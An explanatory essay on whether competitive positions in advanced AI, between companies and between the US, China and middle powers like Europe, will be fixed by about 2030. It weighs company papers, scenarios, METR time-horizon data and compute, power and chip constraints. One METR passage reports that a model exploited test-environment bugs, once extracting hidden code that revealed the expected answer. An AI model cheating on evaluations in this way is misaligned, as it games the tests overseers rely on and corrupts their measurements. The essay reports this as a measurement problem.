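# Whether competitive positions in advanced AI will be fixed by around 2030

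## The claim, its versions and its terms

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some AI companies, policy institutes and researchers argue that the ranking of companies and countries in AI will largely settle by about 2030, which would leave a year or a few years to change it. Their dates differ. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, treats 2026 as the year of decision and 2028 as the year the results will show. *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario by European researchers and investors, runs to March 2031. In September 2026 the economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others published a strategy for Europe with a target of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. They give Europe one year to act, as Stanciuc reported in *A Nobel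 laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...* (2026).

The claim affects when governments should act. If positions become fixed around 2030, a subsidy or treaty can still alter them in 2027 but not in 2033, so a government that believes the claim should move faster and accept more mistakes than it normally would. If positions stay open, it can wait to see which technologies and firms succeed before spending its money.

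The decision window is the period before competitive positions become fixed, when a decision can still change them. Preparation time runs from the start of deliberation until the law or treaty takes effect or the data centre starts operating. The deadline for starting is therefore earlier than 2030, and a measure that needs three years of preparation has to be started by 2027 to take effect by 2030.

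### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers train such a model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips, and each use by a customer requires further calculations. Compute is the processing power used for both training and use, measured in operations, chips or gigawatts of data-centre power.

A trained model is a file of numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer can keep the file private and sell access to the model, or publish the file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot take it back and a foreign government cannot easily cut off its users. Even without the file, a follower can learn from a stronger model by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs.

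Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or model access to other countries. The United States uses them to restrict what Chinese firms can buy. One gap is that US law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so Chinese firms can use data centres abroad to rent chips they may not import. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper in May.

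A company's or country's position is what it has in AI relative to others: its models, compute, customers, and control over things that others need. Such control lets a country hold a strong position without a frontier model. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and everyone who trains frontier models depends on it. The Netherlands is a middle power, a country with real economic and institutional weight but no frontier developer on the scale of those in the United States or China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers of AI.

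Lag and capability gap are easy to confuse. Lag is the calendar time between the leader reaching a level of ability and a follower matching it. The capability gap is the difference in what the two can do on the same day. If an ability doubles every year, a follower with a twelve-month lag has half of what the leader has. If it doubles every four months, the same lag leaves the follower with an eighth. The gap can therefore matter more and more while the lag stays the same, and commentators who report only one of the two can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

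Much of the argument depends on how AI will develop. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary and some writers prefer other terms. Anthropic, for example, uses "transformative AI", which it describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Research feedback means AI systems speeding up the research that produces better ones.

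### How strong a claim, and about whom

People who say that the race will soon be over can mean different things. The mildest version of the claim is that some advantages are hard to overcome. A leader with more chips or better-trained staff will probably still lead in a few years, but a determined rival could pass it. A stronger version is that the companies and countries now at the front may change places among themselves, but nobody else can join them. The strongest version is that one actor will pull ahead and dominate permanently.

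The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens with a "race to achieve global dominance", a phrase that Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes in order to dispute it. Mint's *What's wrong with calling it an 'AI race'?* argues that a race needs a definite finish line, a large reward for crossing it first, and no such reward for those who cross later, and that AI meets none of these conditions. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, also sees no finish line. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster, with a top speed that matters to racing drivers but is of no use to most people. He makes exceptions for cybersecurity and espionage, where the second-best model may not work, and for the companies' stock-market value. Furman's argument weakens the case for dominance across the whole economy, but it allows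 that a lead could matter a lot in a few fields that governments care about.

The claim also depends on which competitors it is about. Companies compete with one another, mostly inside the United States, while the United States competes with China, and both countries are ahead of all others. Anthropic could overtake OpenAI and fall behind again without changing the American position, and China could draw level with the United States without any benefit to Brazil. Turnover among companies is therefore weak evidence about whether a middle power could enter.

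Segal, who directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the bleakest forecast for the middle powers. He says they "will never be able to catch up" if frontier models go on requiring colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI can rapidly improve itself. He does not claim that either condition will hold. He also treats the leading companies as powers in their own right, since they could cut a weaker state off from models or compute in a dispute over tax. These companies can also clash with their own government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Washington does not automatically control an American lead.

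### What would count as fixed

A position is fixed if rivals could not change it within about ten years at a cost they could bear. Applying this definition requires naming a rival that might change the ranking after 2030 and estimating how much the attempt would cost and how many years it would take. Whether the cost is bearable depends on the rival, because a programme that China could afford might ruin Portugal.

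The answer depends on which part of a competitive position is considered. Furman observes that users can easily move from ChatGPT to Claude, and that they don't need to be on the same service as their friends, as they do on Facebook. A lead that rested only on such users would not be fixed, since a rival with a better or cheaper product could quickly undo it. A lead in chipmaking comes closer to being fixed. According to Anthropic, Beijing has put enormous resources into its chip industry, through programmes older than the American controls, but its manufacturers still cannot make advanced chips in sufficient quantity or quality. That record comes from a decade of tightening restrictions and is only limited evidence about the next decade.

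The ten-year threshold is a convention, and a lead too short to meet it could still do lasting harm. A country that is ahead for eighteen months might use that time to take over a supplier its rivals depend on, and the rivals would then stay behind after the original lead had gone. So the test has to cover what a leader could do with a temporary advantage, as well as how long the advantage would last if everyone carried on as before.

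### Anthropic's case for a lead by 2028

In its paper of 14 May 2026, Anthropic argues that most of the improvement in AI has historically come from using more compute, and that American and allied firms make nearly all of the best chips. By this reasoning Chinese developers should be far behind, but the paper puts American models only "at least several months ahead". Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to Chinese talent and to Chinese firms smuggling restricted chips, renting them abroad, and distilling American models through fraudulent accounts.

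Anthropic believes that if the United States and its allies closed both leaks now, they might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The lead would then reinforce itself, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments produce better algorithms, and frontier models increasingly do part of the research on their successors. A commanding lead would also attract allies and talent, enlarging the market for American AI and strengthening the lead further. The company also argues that a comfortable lead would improve safety. When rivals are close, firms feel pressure to release models before taking proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate. A comfortable lead would ease both problems and put Washington in a better position to talk to Beijing about shared risks.

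The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Congress and the administration have closed the leaks, and China does not get the capabilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the leaks remain open and Chinese models trail by a few months. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, adequate systems abroad.

In the same paper, Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won. It prefers to speak of a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic change. It ranks capability first but concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by using them better. Given these qualifications, "lock in" is a strong phrase for a fairly modest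 claim. A lead of one to two years is hard to close, but it would become a fixed position only if the feedback that Anthropic describes kept it from shrinking for a decade. Anthropic gives reasons to expect such feedback but does not measure its strength.

Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a direct interest in the measures it proposes. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and government support for exporting American AI would enlarge its market. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how other American technology firms have invoked competition with China to obtain military partnerships, lighter regulation and export controls, while acknowledging that some of them sincerely believe in the danger. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its figures against other sources, though it does not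 make them wrong.

### Europe 2031 and the slide into dependence

Europe 2031 appeared four weeks later, on 11 June. It is a story of some 18,000 words about a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously, and a friend who founds a company in San Francisco. According to Europe 2031, Europe made three misjudgements between January 2025 and June 2026. It underestimated how fast AI would move, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people and seemed to confirm talk of a bubble. It underestimated how much AI would change. And it overestimated its own ability to catch up, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with its R1 model at low cost and Europeans concluded that compute hardly mattered. Europe 2031 argues that efficiency and compute multiply each other, so whoever has more chips also finds more ways to improve efficiency.

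The events from the summer of 2026 onward are invented. In 2027 criminals use a powerful open-weight model for a wave of ransomware, and the organisations that had switched to weaker European AI out of principle suffer most. In 2028 the United States forces the Dutch government to halt exports of ASML's older machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return. In 2029 compute is so scarce that the United States rations access to frontier AI by country. Most of Europe is placed in the second tier and loses half of its allocation from American cloud companies. In 2030 American buyers take over failing European carmakers. By March 2031 the United States is demanding control of ASML, and Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China, or stand alone.

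The mechanism here differs from Anthropic's. Europe's bargaining power becomes fixed because each concession removes something it could have bargained with and leaves it weaker when the next demand comes. On frontier models, co-author Daan Juijn said in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction on AI* that Europe should already assume it has lost the competition by default. On that view, Europe can no longer join the leading group, and the remaining question is whether it can make itself indispensable to that group. *Europe 2031* recommends building data centres on European soil with American partners and forming a coalition of middle powers, some of which control parts of the chip supply chain. It also recommends labour-market reform on Danish lines, a push in robotics and industrial AI, and a hopeful account of the technology that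 voters could support.

In the epilogue of *Europe 2031*, set in 2034, the official recalls a superior who thought Europe had ten years left to act, and she adds that it had two. That is a line of dialogue, and *Europe 2031* says its storyline is "not meant to be a prediction". A story can show that a path is conceivable but not how likely it is, and Frederike objects in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* that this one depends on a whole chain of assumptions. Schaefer reports in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (2026) that two days after the scenario was published, the US government told Anthropic to bar foreigners from its newest model, a real counterpart to an event the scenario had placed in 2029.

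Seven people wrote the scenario in a personal capacity with the journalist Tom Chivers. They say they took no money from the AI industry and have no profit motive, and that Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank, paid modest costs such as the website. Their jobs still bear on the subject. Juijn and Alex Petropoulos work for Arq, which exists to prepare Europe for transformative AI. Judith Dada is a partner in a venture capital fund, and such funds could gain if Europe followed the scenario's advice to steer capital into AI infrastructure and robotics. Michiel Bakker does research at Google DeepMind, part of a company that sells the kind of cloud capacity the scenario calls for Europe to host.

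### What would have to be true

Behind both documents, and behind the claim in general, stands a series of conditions:

1. By about 2030, AI becomes capable enough that having the best model, or access to it, makes a large difference to a country's wealth or security.
2. The growth of compute slows at around the same time. While the world's stock of chips multiplies every few years, a latecomer can still build a large share of it from new production; after a slowdown, what each side already owns counts for longer.
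3. Research feedback widens the lead. For this, as the Mint columnist points out, the gains must compound faster than they leak to others, and must escape diminishing returns.
4. Chips and data centres remain in few hands, and those outside cannot raise their share much.
5. Followers cannot cheaply reproduce what the leaders have done, whether by distillation, by hiring or by their own research.
6. Customers who choose a supplier early stay with it.
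7. A state that leads for a time can use that time to keep others down, for instance by withholding models or chips.
8. Institutions can still act before the decision window closes, and acting early costs less than waiting would.

All of these except the last, which concerns what to do about the claim, bear on whether it is true, and no version needs all of them. For an advantage that is hard to close, scarce hardware or loyal customers might be enough. A closed group of leaders needs both concentrated hardware and slow imitation, since easy copying would let newcomers in even if chips stayed scarce. Permanent dominance needs either research feedback that advances the leader faster than any leaks can help rivals catch up, or a state willing and able to disable its rivals. Fast progress alone does not establish any of these outcomes. CFG, a European think tank, treated the speed of progress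 and the concentration of development as separate axes in its five scenarios for advanced AI.

A version of the claim that depends on several conditions is less likely than it seems when told as a story. For illustration, if it required five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The actual conditions affect one another, because strong research feedback would also bring powerful AI sooner and make imitation harder. The true probability could therefore be well above the product of the separate probabilities, but the conclusion may still be improbable even if every condition is plausible.

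## How soon AI could reach the level the claim assumes

Competitive positions can settle by 2030 in the way the claim describes only if the best AI models make a large difference by then. Forecasters disagree about when that will happen, partly because they are forecasting different things. AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a stronger system, the superhuman AI researcher, as one so capable that a company would rather rely on such systems alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The highest milestone, which the group treats as AGI, is an AI at least as good as the best experts at virtually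 all cognitive tasks. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and CFG, sets the bar lower, at AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work.

Which milestone matters depends on how a position would become fixed. If AI fixes it by speeding up AI research, the milestone is an automated researcher, or perhaps only a very good automated coder, which a company can keep for internal use. For AI to determine how rich a country is, it has to be able to do a large share of office work, which is closer to AGI, and employers then have to adopt it. Security services may need far less capable AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, AI has already found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades. The best model may therefore already be very valuable in cybersecurity,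 while the research and economic versions of the claim still depend on systems that do not exist.

### How METR measures progress

Many forecasts of automated coding start from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a short program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or a researcher's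 estimate where METR had no usable timing.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), so a smaller β puts it further below the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a shallow slope of roughly 0.6, meaning that the model completes some very long tasks and fails some short ones.

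A 12-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes much sooner.

### Seven months, four months or 89 days

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. The first four rows below come from that update. The last three come from METR's data as corrected in March, when fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent values by up to 20%.

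| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 h | 1.2–3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h | 2.0–8.0 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h |

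Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they are fitted to different stretches of this series. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. METR's January update gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project's two main forecasters put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months.

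The 89-day figure is the least reliable. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so much of the apparent speed comes from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range the frontier moved through during 2025. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the measured acceleration is wrong too.

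Another forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a reason to expect some slowing. It links the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers or completed tasks. Developers used little compute on this at first and could increase it very quickly. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. According to 80,000 Hours, it already takes up more than half of training compute. However, AI's help with research could speed growth up.

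The projected horizon for 2030 depends heavily on the doubling time. 80,000 Hours puts the 80% horizon of the best models at three hours in September 2026, 40 months before January 2030. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double ten times by then and reach 3 × 2^10 = 3,072 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work at METR's count of 167 hours per working month. If it doubles every seven months, it will double 5.7 times and reach about 157 hours, just short of a working month. An error in the starting value matters much less. If the true starting figure were an hour and a half, each result would arrive one doubling later, a delay of four or seven months.

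It is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, cut the horizon he thinks is required from three years to one year at 80% success because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the arithmetic above, a one-year horizon would arrive in late 2029 with four-month doublings and in early 2032 with seven-month doublings. The group's model can produce earlier dates because it allows each doubling to take less time than the last. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors points out in a note for METR (2026) that there is little data on how strong this effect will be. Changing that parameter can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

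### Why the measurements stop at about 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tracker's task suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies near or beyond the end of the data, so the estimate depends increasingly on the shape of the fitted curve.

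A March analysis by METR (2026) showed how much such choices can change a result. A METR researcher changed Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes. Although the new record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to account for failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the researcher suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

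Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust, but it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. For the most recent models, the time horizon can therefore no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

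### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In August 2026 AI Futures Project put the index at 161 points, rising by about 15 points a year. The project's model assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in developers' inputs. If the index kept rising at that rate, it would reach about 212 in January 2030.

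A score of 212 has no agreed meaning in terms of jobs or research. AI Futures Project tried to interpret the scale by comparing scores with revenue, and found that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. That relation cannot hold until 2030. 80,000 Hours says frontier AI now earns roughly $100 billion a year, and the relation would raise that to some $250 trillion, more than the output of the world economy. AI Futures Project itself expects revenue growth to slow.

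In November 2026 METR published evidence that progress may have sped up. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. If the whole frontier sustained twice the old pace, the index would reach 212 in spring 2028.

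Part of that finding rests on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi concedes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Outsiders cannot determine which reading is right, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The report is significant evidence of faster progress at one company, measured on well-specified tests.

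### Reliability, real jobs and physical work

A model that succeeds half the time is of little use to an employer who cannot easily check its work. According to METR's note on limitations, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The usual reply is that reliability is improving too. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate. On that evidence, requiring 80% success rather than 50% delays a given horizon by two or three doublings. The benefit of greater reliability can also arrive suddenly. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an agent that gets each step of a 20-step job right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in ten, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about eight in ten.

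Recent figures fit this reply less well. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 49 minutes to 70. Some of the difference may come from METR's choice of curve, since reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% ones. METR expects the trend at 99% to look similar, but it has not been measured, and measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The reply therefore works best for research and coding, where software can check much of the output, and less well for a hospital or a power grid.

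METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each one is self-contained and a computer can score it. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on some of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to about half an hour to an hour and a half of an insider's work. Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks for messiness, such as whether the task was novel or its environment changed during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. None of these tasks involves working with other people for months, as most projects of that length do.

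Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports this objection with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart suggests. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some progress. Still, Naam's evidence concerns actual work, and it is compatible with METR's finding of faster progress on tests at Anthropic. Where the two conflict, his data deserve more weight in judging whether AI will soon replace researchers, because most research is work that nobody has specified in advance.

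AI is much further behind on physical and social tasks. METR's note estimates that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Negele and colleagues observed in late 2025 that impressive robot demonstrations often relied on a remote human operator, and that Claude could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. METR replies that other domains show similar exponential growth from a lower base. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, which would take about two years if horizons doubled every four months and three to four years if they doubled every seven. At the slower rate, much of this work would remain out of reach in 2030. That would hardly hold back an automated AI researcher, which doesn't need physical skills, but it would limit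 what a lead in AI could do for a country's factories or army.

### What the forecasts say about 2030

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have changed a lot in one year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A median is the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance of the event, so Lifland still thought it slightly more likely than not that no automated coder would exist at the start of 2030.

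By August the group had added a second method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Kokotajlo's version assumes that coding now runs at twice the unassisted rate and that the gain over the unassisted rate doubles every five months. He estimates that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times the unassisted rate. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times that rate, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. A third method uses revenue. The group found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the parameters for each and acknowledge that they may have favoured values that fit their existing views.

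Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model gave 70% for January 2030, but he lowered it because the model seemed overconfident. These figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from regulation or voluntary pauses, so the probability that an automated coder will actually exist by 2030 is lower.

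After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching that milestone before 2029 at 50%. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, who also takes the danger of rapid progress very seriously, puts the chance for 2027 below 50%. His caution seems better founded. METR's own estimates range from a modest acceleration to a tripling, and the forecast by Lifland and colleagues moved a long way after one partly redacted report, which suggests that it could move back just as fast.

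Forecasts of AGI are later and less precise. Negele and colleagues consider it plausible between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier. They reviewed material published up to November 2025, before most of the 2026 results, and their range is meant for planning and doesn't assign a probability to 2030. Two of those colleagues, Juijn and Michiel Bakker, later helped write *Europe 2031*, so the study and the scenario are not independent. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to take up careers reducing AI risk, thinks AGI by 2035 is more likely than not. It gives AGI by 2030 a "significant probability" but no number. It expects a general digital worker, able to do most jobs that need only a computer, in the early 2030s.

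Many of these forecasters belong to the same small community, and Mother Jones notes that others dispute many of its premises. According to 80,000 Hours, many experts expect AGI to take much longer, although every group it reviewed has greatly shortened its estimates in recent years. An automated coder before 2030 is a reasonable central expectation if nobody slows development and the recent trend holds. An automated researcher by then is plausible but much less certain, because coding is only part of research. The evidence for AGI across the economy by 2030 is weaker still.

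A delay could also be longer than current trends suggest. 80,000 Hours argues that spending on compute and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. If AI has not begun to sustain its own progress by then, the remaining steps could take until the late 2030s.

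## Why growth in computing may slow around 2030

Forecasts often focus on 2030 because the inputs to AI progress are growing much faster than the economy that pays for them. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute available for training and running AI triples every year, and the number of AI researchers is also rising quickly. An input can outgrow the economy for a while by taking a larger share of a resource, such as technology companies' cash, advanced chip production or the electricity supply. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the input must eventually grow no faster than the resource itself.

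80,000 Hours expects progress to slow after about 2030 unless AI can sustain it. AI would have to earn enough to pay for each larger round of training before investors give up, and contribute to research before companies run out of people to hire. If it fails, compute grows more slowly, researchers run fewer experiments, and better algorithms take longer to find. Progress that used to take two years might then take five to seven. 80,000 Hours expects the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032.

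The author's very rough estimate is a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within a few years and a 30% chance of a medium path, on which progress begins to slow around 2029 but such AI still arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, and any of these numbers could move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day". The medium path includes both a slowdown and AGI, so "AGI or slowdown" is too simple a summary.

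### Money

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion over the whole year. Epoch AI found that capital investment by these four companies and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since the spring of 2023, while cash from their operations had grown by about 23% a year. On those trends, investment would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026.

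The four largest companies together invested about $26 billion more than their operating cash that quarter. In *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, 王 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that investment exceeded operating cash by $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Based on Epoch's trends, investment would have overtaken operating cash in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. Both got there early, although Alphabet also had to pay a $5.2 billion EU fine and stock up on the AI chips it sells.

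Profitable companies can borrow to cover a shortfall, so it does not yet cap their spending. These four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. S&P, the ratings agency, expects six large builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Further growth now depends on lenders and shareholders, who can lose patience. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12% in a day, their worst fall ever. Amazon's shares also fell, although its cloud revenue had grown by 39%. Its chief executive promised "meaningfully more" investment in 2027.

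If spending kept growing by 70% a year from $730 billion, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, or about 6% of today's world output. 80,000 Hours thinks even spending trillions could become affordable if AI revenue reaches trillions, which might take one to three years on current trends. So money will limit growth in computing only if revenue falls short. Forecasters have predicted the peak too early before. In August 2025, for example, Omdia (2025), a market research firm, expected annual shipments of AI chips to grow by less than 7% a year, from $207 billion to $286 billion by 2030.

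### Power

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then, and that power would run short first. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips needing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

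Epoch thought there would probably be enough power. It projected that American AI data centres would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, and that the best-equipped company could use 26% of that, or 8 gigawatts, for one run spread over several sites. Its estimates for such a run ranged from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

Companies have since built faster than Epoch's path, which implies roughly 8 gigawatts in the United States by mid-2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's worldwide power draw at tens of gigawatts. American companies own most of that compute, though not all of it is in the United States. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts, already within the 1 to 5 gigawatts that the study considered likely for a single campus by 2030.

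The projection for training runs is harder to check. The largest run Epoch knows of, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The projection for 2030 is 2 × 10^29, which is 400 times as large. If the record grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach that level in early 2029.

Power could still become the tightest limit later. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if chip sales hold steady, and that another tenfold increase would take 40%. Since electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Epoch estimated that new gas or solar plants could be ready three to five years after a decision to build them, so the decision to build plants for 2030 must come by 2027 at the latest.

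### Chips

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures all the leading AI chips. Production of these chips has been able to grow much faster than TSMC's capacity because they displaced chips for phones and other products. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now take about half of the most advanced capacity. Once that share doubles, there would be no other chips left to displace, and output could grow only as fast as TSMC opens new factories, which need lithography machines from ASML. 80,000 Hours considers it possible that ASML could support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year.

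Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects slower growth. It estimates that annual growth has fallen from a historical factor of 3.4 to about 2.2 now and will fall to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of the same machines. Both forecasts draw on work by AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

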